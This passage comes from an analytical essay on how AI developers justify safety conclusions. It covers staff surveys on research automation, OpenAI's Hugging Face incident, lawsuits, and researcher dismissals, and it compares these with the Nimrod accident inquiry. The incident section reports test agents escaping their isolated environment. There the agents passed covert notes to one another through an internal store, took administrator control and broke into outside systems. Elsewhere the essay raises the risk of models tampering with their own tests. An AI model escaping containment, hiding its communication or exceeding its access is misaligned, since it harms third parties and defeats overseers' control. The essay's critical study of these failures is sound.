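| Participants | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 16, including general research and infrastructure staff |
| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more likely than not that, within three months of better scaffolding and tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher? |
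| Limit set in advance | Threshold ruled out if under half say yes and the median productivity boost is below threefold | None |
| Median productivity gain | 100%, or a doubling | 100% |
| Published conclusion | None of 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold | None of 16 thought it had |

The first survey supports its conclusion fairly well. According to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 system card, participants spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research and kept notes. Two of them called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but neither thought it had reached the threshold. The limit set in advance was loose, since Anthropic would still have met that part of it if eight of the 18 participants had said the model reached the threshold, but the actual result was well within the limit.

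By Opus 4.6, Anthropic was relying much more on the survey. The model had passed the limits on most of the automated tests. In one task, it made a piece of code 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold and 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic equates a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic called its case that the model had not reached the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the case rested primarily on the survey.

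In their first answers, eleven of the sixteen people thought it unlikely that three months of improvements would turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. By its account, each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The card's summary then reports that "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could be made into a replacement.

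The missing answer, which METR found had been counted as a "no", came from one of these five people. Anthropic thought that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's more exact version was that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

Asking people to explain a surprising answer is sensible, but asking only those who gave alarming answers corrects mistakes in one direction. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees think a model could replace a researcher and 70 do not, and that a tenth of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. 34 people then tick yes. If the company contacts those 34, it finds the seven who made a mistake and reports 27, but it misses the three who meant yes and ticked no. The correction turns a small overestimate of the danger into a small underestimate. People may also soften an answer when a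 colleague writes to ask about it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

The survey's wording could have pushed answers the same way. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a stricter level of safeguards), and its first line said that staff's answers were one of the main inputs on whether ASL-4 applied. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these faults minor. It was more troubled that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen respondents had thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could truthfully have written that none of them believed it could. METR suggested adding an option for chances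 below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic could have left the five answers as they were. Five of 16 is under a third, and the median productivity gain had not changed, so the result would have met the limits from the Opus 4.5 survey, although the two questions differed. The company might have reached the same decision while reporting more doubt, but it published a headline figure that overstated the agreement in the survey. It also printed the split of eleven, three and two in the same card, so outsiders could compare the summary with the answers.

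Anthropic's choice of participants is harder to criticise. The company moved away from its heaviest users because their work may be unusually easy to automate, and it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. Both groups give a biased picture, and the company could compare them only with a larger sample.

For both models, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision after a team called Alignment Stress Testing had criticised the report on the model's abilities. The survey for Opus 4.6 was mainly meant to inform the officer. Anthropic had not set a limit on yes answers in advance, so the two executives had to decide how many would have been too many after they had seen the count.

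Anthropic had also made the decision matter less. In the Opus 4.5 card, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report sets out the argument that the threshold would require. Anthropic wrote one for Opus 4.6 but published it only after the release. So even if the executives were wrong about the threshold, the model still had most of the documentation that crossing it would have required. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and it was not on track to get the answer reliably right for Opus 5.

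Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The company concluded that the model's research abilities were comparable to those of the earlier Claude Mythos 5, and that it was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Testing for acceleration partly addresses METR's objection that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced any researcher.

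Anthropic's alignment argument for Opus 5 relied mainly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as very low risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits, so its risk was also very low. This approach saves a great deal of work if the earlier assessment was sound, but it carries over any errors in that assessment. The following month Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low".

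### The test environment before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for material that would help them with the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI described as comparable in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. While the test ran, the safety of everyone outside therefore depended on the claim that the agents could not get out.

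The evidence for that claim was mostly the design itself. Agents fetched software from an internal store, a product called Artifactory, so that they would not have to contact the internet directly, and network controls restricted other routes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened to this arrangement in the ten weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did at the time |
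|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the store, and failed | No response recorded |
| 12–26 May | Agents left notes for one another in the store, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
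| 4–6 July | Heavy activity by agents put the store out of action | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and closed the routes they knew of |
| 7–8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

Every row before the last describes a defeater for the claim that the environment was isolated. Some may have been discovered only in the later investigation, and OpenAI does not indicate that anyone noticed the 8 May attempt at the time. But staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June responders recognised that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network.

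The clearest failure is that what responders knew did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. Responders had identified the message board more than a week before OpenAI rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July, but at the time of the rebuild these leaders did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. When the restart went ahead on 7 July, they therefore lacked a reason for doubt that others in the company already had. OpenAI does not name anyone who approved the restart, so it is unclear from the report whether those people knew about the board.

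OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. A test of hacking is supposed to produce hacking, so they could easily have taken an alert about agents scanning a network as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incident, and that the experts needed to recognise it are spread across several teams. It had also focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning more on employees' use of coding agents than on research. The episode resembles what Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, in which staff grow used to warning signs, but it would look much the same if the responders had been busy and had never heard about the events of May. Telling the two explanations apart would require the responders' messages from that week.

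The restart also relied on a broader claim than the repairs supported. Between 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed a password that many research tasks had shared, blocked the weaknesses that agents had used, and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. These changes supported the claim that agents could not get out by the same route, but to resume the tests, the company also needed the claim that they would not find a different one. The agents had already exploited more than one weakness, including one that the store's maker did not know about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and one succeeded a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

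OpenAI could not have listed the weakness that the agents used next, because nobody had discovered it, so the error was honest in that narrow sense. But a safety case for the restart would have had to address whether agents that kept finding weaknesses would find another, and by July the company had good evidence that they would.

The report's tone is milder than the events in its timeline suggest. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. One section heading still describes the hacking tests as "conducted in a secure environment". OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between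 agents. Yet its own timeline shows all three occurring in ordinary training runs in May. That month, agents doing unrelated work also used other people's leaked credentials to create files on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the later break-in. The timeline is the more reliable part of the report because OpenAI had nothing to gain by inventing those dates.

OpenAI also claims that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may well be true, but people who build a monitor after an incident can make sure that it catches that incident, so the claim is only modest evidence that the system would catch the next one. An earlier alert might not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because responders did receive one on 27 June, two weeks before it happened, and the test continued.

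Outsiders checked parts of the account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate the main findings alongside OpenAI's outside lawyers, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI writes that it is "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. Outsiders were thus asked to explain the agents' conduct, while the company would examine the conduct of its own staff, which is more important for understanding how a wrong belief persisted despite so many contrary signs.

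OpenAI has since removed the store from that research environment and tightened the network controls. Its safety, security and research teams are now expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is false. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also defining who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were unclear before.

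### Anthropic's belief that its tests were isolated

Anthropic similarly assumed that its own tests of hacking ability were isolated, but a review found that some were misconfigured. A wrong setting is a simpler failure than an escape through an unknown weakness. Staff can often catch it by trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment before the agents start. A log of these attempts would be better evidence for a safety case than the intention of whoever set up the test.

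Anthropic had already described pressures that make such errors more likely. Its Opus 4.6 card says that staff, "under time pressure", used the model extensively to debug its own testing software and analyse the results. Anthropic warned that teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It was concerned that a misaligned model could tamper with its own tests, a risk it judged small for Opus 4.6. Nothing connects this practice to the wrong settings, but a team that does not fully understand its testing software will find it hard to vouch for the software's ability to contain a model.

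Whether Anthropic went beyond its evidence depends on whether anyone had tested the isolation. If staff had tested it and a later change broke it, the belief that it worked had merely gone out of date. If nobody had tested it, the company was relying on a claim with almost no evidence behind it, even though it was easy to check.

### Decisions to hold back

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI became much quicker to stop work. It shut down the research model mainly responsible, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of that model and its derivatives. In August it paused part of its work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber abilities.

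By then OpenAI knew that on 19 July, agents running on another internal model in Astra's family had regained administrator control of the company's store and gone on to take over part of its cloud systems. The agents had partly relied on keys and code left behind by earlier agents. OpenAI stresses that this model was distinct from Astra and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The episode was therefore indirect evidence about Astra, but it was a strong reason not to assume that Astra was incapable, and it probably influenced the August assessment.

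That decision fitted its evidence well, because inconclusive tests can support the claim "we cannot rule it out" but not "the model cannot do it". In June, by contrast, the on-call staff had signs of real misconduct in front of them and saw no need to stop. By August the evidence was stronger, and the company had also suffered a public failure. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the new caution.

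OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model, that autumn because of how it behaved. Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the reason as insufficient alignment. In April 2025 the company had launched a model despite unease about its behaviour, because users rated it well. After that launch it promised to let such concerns block a release. The two cases differ, since a model that may act against its instructions is more dangerous than one that flatters users, and by the autumn OpenAI was under intense scrutiny. But the decision is hard to explain if the company still gave concerns about behaviour as little weight as it had in 2025.

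Holding back a model is costly, so it is better evidence of what leaders believe than a statement of principle. But a company may have other reasons to wait, such as legal exposure or fear of another embarrassing incident, and it has a strong incentive to publicise decisions that make it look careful. Outsiders hear much less about models that passed a doubtful review without trouble, so published accounts cannot show how often companies choose caution.

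A pause also postpones the hardest decision, which is whether to resume. OpenAI was right to take the compromised store offline on 5 July, but wrong to resume the tests two days later. With Astra, it went from a partial pause in August to a Critical designation and a limited release in September. It had not found the model less capable in the meantime, so the case for release had to rest on the new safeguards and on the limits on who could use the model's most dangerous abilities.

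## Insider testimony, leaks and lawsuits

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't name anyone who approved it. People who have worked inside AI companies are often more specific, but some of their claims are easier to check than others. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying. A leaked document shows what somebody wrote, but not why. Readers can weigh a named critic's motives, but they have to trust the reporter about an anonymous critic. A lawsuit begins with allegations that no court has tested. Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because Elon Musk's lawsuit put its leaders under oath. The smaller amount of evidence about other companies doesn't show that they behave better.

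### Approval by the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In the spring of 2026, a jury heard a claim by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, that OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity. Whether executives had respected the safety board became an issue in the trial.

The most direct sworn testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*, reports Murati's account that Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. He probably meant the same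 episode, and his accusation doesn't add to her evidence because it is a lawyer's contention.

Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as simply an opponent.

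Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about Microsoft's release of a version of GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell said this model was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

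The journalist Keach Hagey gave a second-hand account of a third incident in her 2025 book *The Optimist*. She reported that Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

Two former directors also testified about Altman's candour in general. Toner described a pattern of behaviour that included "resistance of board oversight", and Natasha McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

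Altman rejected this portrayal under oath, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). With this he answered the general charge, but a dated message from the legal department would be better evidence of whether the lawyers had cleared the model than either his word or Murati's.

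Skipping a review is a different fault from overstating a safety conclusion. If Campbell is right about the model in India, releasing it did little harm, and nobody seems to have claimed that the board had found it safe. Murati's account is closer to overstatement, because an executive who hears that the lawyers have waived a review may assume they had a good reason, and may become more confident in a model that nobody has examined further. Hagey's account is closer still. In it, Altman told the directors about approvals that did not exist, and Toner discovered this through the simple check of asking for the documents.

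David Schizer, a non-profit governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers, testified that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right not to judge the decision by its outcome, but his answer assumed that Molo's facts were true, so it does not help to establish them. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift away from its charitable origins, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati.

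### Less time for testing

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Its sources were anonymous employees, who said the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

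The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some testing from months to days. Its sources, also anonymous, blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. The two reports concern different launches, which makes a pattern more likely, but some of the same people may have spoken to both newspapers.

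Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a certain flaw in each week they look, and a 50% chance of finding it within four weeks. In one week, their chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or about 16%. If automation doubles how much they can search in a week, it rises to about 29%. So even if OpenAI's reply is true, the testers could still be less likely to find the flaw than before. Some work is also hard to speed up, such as retraining a model to learn what a determined attacker could make it do.

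A company that tests a model for only a week can still report the result accurately if staff say that they looked briefly, found nothing and remain unsure. It overstates the evidence if they approve the model in the same words they would have used after a month of testing. Neither newspaper's account establishes that this happened, and finding out would require comparing the drafts of the safety conclusion with the testing schedule.

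The people responsible for the testing were changing too. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness weeks before this became public in April 2025. His predecessor had also left the role without a public announcement, in July 2024. A company spokesperson said OpenAI had put all governance of this work under the Safety Advisory Group. That might have made responsibility clearer or left the testers without a senior person to ask for more time.

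The GPT-4o launch also features in a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI put profit above safety when it launched the model (Newsmax, *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths*, 2025). OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT did not directly cause Raine's death and that he had used it improperly (News, *ChatGPT accused in the suicide of a young man*, 2025).

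OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training might weaken over long conversations. ChatGPT might direct a user to a crisis line at first but fail to do so later. If so, evidence from short conversations would not have justified a safety conclusion about people who talk to the model for months. But the acknowledgement came more than a year after GPT-4o's launch, and it does not show what the people who approved the model knew at the time.

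### Meta's chatbot rules and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Some of its examples allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them.

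Meta accepted that the document was real, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous account. It is unclear what each approver had read. The ethicist might have considered the examples and accepted them, or might have signed a long document after checking a few pages. The second would fit the theory that reviewers rely on one another, and comments on earlier drafts could help show which happened. If Meta is right that the examples contradicted its policies, three departments approved the document without catching or correcting the contradiction.

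In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had designated High for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required. If so, OpenAI might have broken California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI said it was complying with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

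The complaint is an untested allegation, and the two sides disagree mainly about what the rule means. If OpenAI's reading is right, the remaining question is whether it had enough evidence that the model lacked this kind of autonomy. OpenAI had designated the model High as a precaution, which avoided relying on an inability argument about cyberattacks, but it then relied on an inability argument about autonomy to decide which safeguards to use.

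### California's complaint against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and that its testing created a public nuisance.

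California is asking a court to order safer testing, make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count the violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's testing could easily matter more than the penalties.

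According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the central allegation from Bonta's office is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment". TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. If that is true, OpenAI kept relying on a containment claim that its own evidence had already undermined.

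OpenAI's published timeline partly supports this. Some staff had clear warnings by June, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard about all of them. The state may only need to show that OpenAI as a whole had the warnings. Explaining how people came to approve restarting the tests in July would require knowing who had received the warnings.

The attorney general's office is less definite on this point in one passage. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the office's allegation that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs would mean OpenAI knew about them, but it could have missed them through poor monitoring or bad luck. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public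 safety* reports that Bonta wrote in his newsletter, the Sunday after filing the suit, that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", leaving out the possibility that it had missed them.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to at least 80 "cyber incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some were serious. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

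When staff discovered these incidents matters more than how many there were. If OpenAI found 75 of them in a review after July, the total would still be evidence that containment had worked badly, but little evidence of what anyone knew when the tests resumed. If staff had logged 40 of them by June, the case that the company went beyond its evidence would be very strong.

In a statement quoted by Reuters, Bonta also blames the culture inside OpenAI, where he believes growth and speed come before safety. Records of a manager refusing to delay a test, or of an underfunded monitoring team, might support this, but the state may not have them yet. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and redacted messages. If that is all the state received, much of its complaint probably repeats what OpenAI has already published, and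 treating it as a separate source would count the same evidence twice.

In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's technical report, the independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's misconfigured tests support his first point, but that point concerns whether the suit is fair. Neither it nor the later safeguards establish what OpenAI knew in July.

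Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, the suit alleges that they "knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings". The same month, 42 attorneys general demanded documents on subjects including sycophancy and company policies. These documents might eventually reveal who approved the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. In September a public-interest law group sued over Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. No court has ruled on California's claims.

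### What employees can say

Outsiders learn about doubtful approvals mainly from people willing to describe them, and employment terms affect who is willing. Non-disparagement terms go further than confidentiality terms because they forbid criticism even when it is true and reveals no secret. In May 2024, Vox published documents showing that OpenAI had threatened to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they accepted non-disparagement terms. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former employees from their non-disparagement terms.

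SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee could report a safety conclusion that the evidence plainly did not support. But SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or outside assessors, and a report to the attorney general may stay confidential for years. The law may therefore help regulators learn of a bad approval long before the public does.

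The clearest dispute over employee speech began in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Korbak wrote that he was told verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really dismissed for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang warning the remaining staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

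OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the full statement, in which the company also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers described and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not give details. OpenAI may sincerely regard Korbak's conversation with METR as a leak, while he regards it as his job. The messages would be the best evidence, but neither side has published them.

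Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to say may decide to say less. The three researchers told the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group in writing that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. All three bodies depend on staff to tell them about reasons to doubt a safety case. OpenAI could test the researchers' claim by comparing how many written objections staff filed in the months before and after the dismissals.

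A year earlier, Joshua Achiam had voiced a related fear while still at OpenAI, where he was then head of mission alignment. The company had subpoenaed the communications of several of its critics, including The Midas Project. It said it was looking for links to Musk and to competitors, while the critics called it intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Achiam objected publicly, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". His objection is some evidence that dissent was possible, though he plainly did not think it was safe.

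Public silence is weak evidence that an approval was sound. Suppose 20 people know that a manager removed a serious doubt from a safety case, and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking publicly. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Those who do speak are also unusual, because many have already left, lost their jobs or joined a competitor.

### Pressures that the accounts share

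| Pressure | Who reports it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch dates | Anonymous staff, on GPT-4o | Several people, but one newspaper's report of one launch |
| Competitors | Anonymous sources in 2025; OpenAI, on the cost of its pause in training | More than one source, including the company |
| Revenue and growth | Campbell, under oath; the Raine family, Florida and California, in lawsuits | One sworn account and several untested allegations |
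| Equity | Exit documents from 2024 | Strong evidence of pressure to keep quiet, none of its effect on an approval |
| Fear of speaking up | Three dismissed researchers; Achiam | Four named people; OpenAI denies punishing dissent |

Campbell testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research towards products while she worked there, and that it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI. She described the company's general direction but did not connect it to an unsound safety conclusion. The dismissed researchers' accounts have the same limit, since none of them has publicly identified an approval that went through because people were afraid to object.

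Pressure on a company is easier to document than the effect of that pressure on a decision. The reports about GPT-4o come closest to showing both, because they connect a fixed launch date to a shorter test of a particular model. But the people who approved the launch have not said publicly how confident they were, or whether another three weeks of testing could have changed their minds.

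## Accident inquiries in defence, spaceflight and aviation

Investigators of several accidents in older industries have traced doubtful approvals from the first warning to the final signature, because they could read internal papers and question the people who signed. Nobody has yet done this for an approval at an AI company. In the first accident discussed here, a British military aircraft caught fire in 2006 after its safety case had failed to deal with the fire risk.

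### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary of his *Nimrod Review* (2009), in which he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

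The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for over 30 years. Work on the Nimrod's case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which was responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

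Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption among these people that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But 30 years without a loss of this kind shows only, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of one was below about 10% (three divided by the number of years). British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989, so by 2005 the relevant record covered only about 16 years, which raises the limit to nearly 20%. Both figures assume a constant risk, but the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was using them heavily.

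People who already believed the Nimrod was safe treated its safety case as paperwork. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Haddon-Cave called it an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff gathered old design documents to demonstrate safety instead of looking for gaps. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

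When BAE finished its two phases, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many open hazards, BAE had recommended only vague "further work".

Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 BAE gave the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. BAE could have presented the unfinished safety case honestly by telling the ministry that two-fifths of the hazards were unresolved. The ministry could then have paid for more work or openly accepted the risk. But the concealment was easy to discover, because BAE's own reports listed the open hazards. The approval went ahead only because the people who received the reports did not read them properly.

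The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully, follow its own safety plan, or properly appoint an independent safety auditor. QinetiQ sent somebody who was inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

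QinetiQ's signature therefore added no evidence, although a later reader would have counted it as an independent check. The wording of a sign-off can make this mistake easier. A UK Ministry of Defence procedure defines three kinds of sign-off. A signatory who "agrees" a safety report accepts that it fairly represents the situation, within their own knowledge. One who "endorses" it asserts that it meets policy, procedures and good practice, and one who "authorises" it asserts that it may be issued and takes responsibility. Under these definitions, someone who knows very little can truthfully agree a report, and someone can endorse it without having tested whether the system is safe.

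After the handover, the ministry's team still had to deal with the open hazards, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Engineers usually grade a hazard by combining its severity with its likelihood, so a fire that would destroy the aircraft can still count as tolerable if they think it unlikely enough. Army Technology reports that George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that it had graded the chance of an explosion "improbable". He said the team should have chosen a higher grade, which would have led to further action. The team had accepted an unresolved catastrophic hazard because it judged an explosion unlikely, on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

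The team also received a warning in November 2004, four months before it completed the safety case, when a duct of the type covered by H73 ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture undermined any claim that a dangerous duct failure was improbable, but nobody reconsidered the case in response.

Haddon-Cave traced part of this carelessness to the ministry's finances. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of his review, he describes a goal of cutting the logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years, repeated reorganisations, and growing demands from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people for its work. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry later removed a layer of supervision above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave thought these pressures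 partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them.

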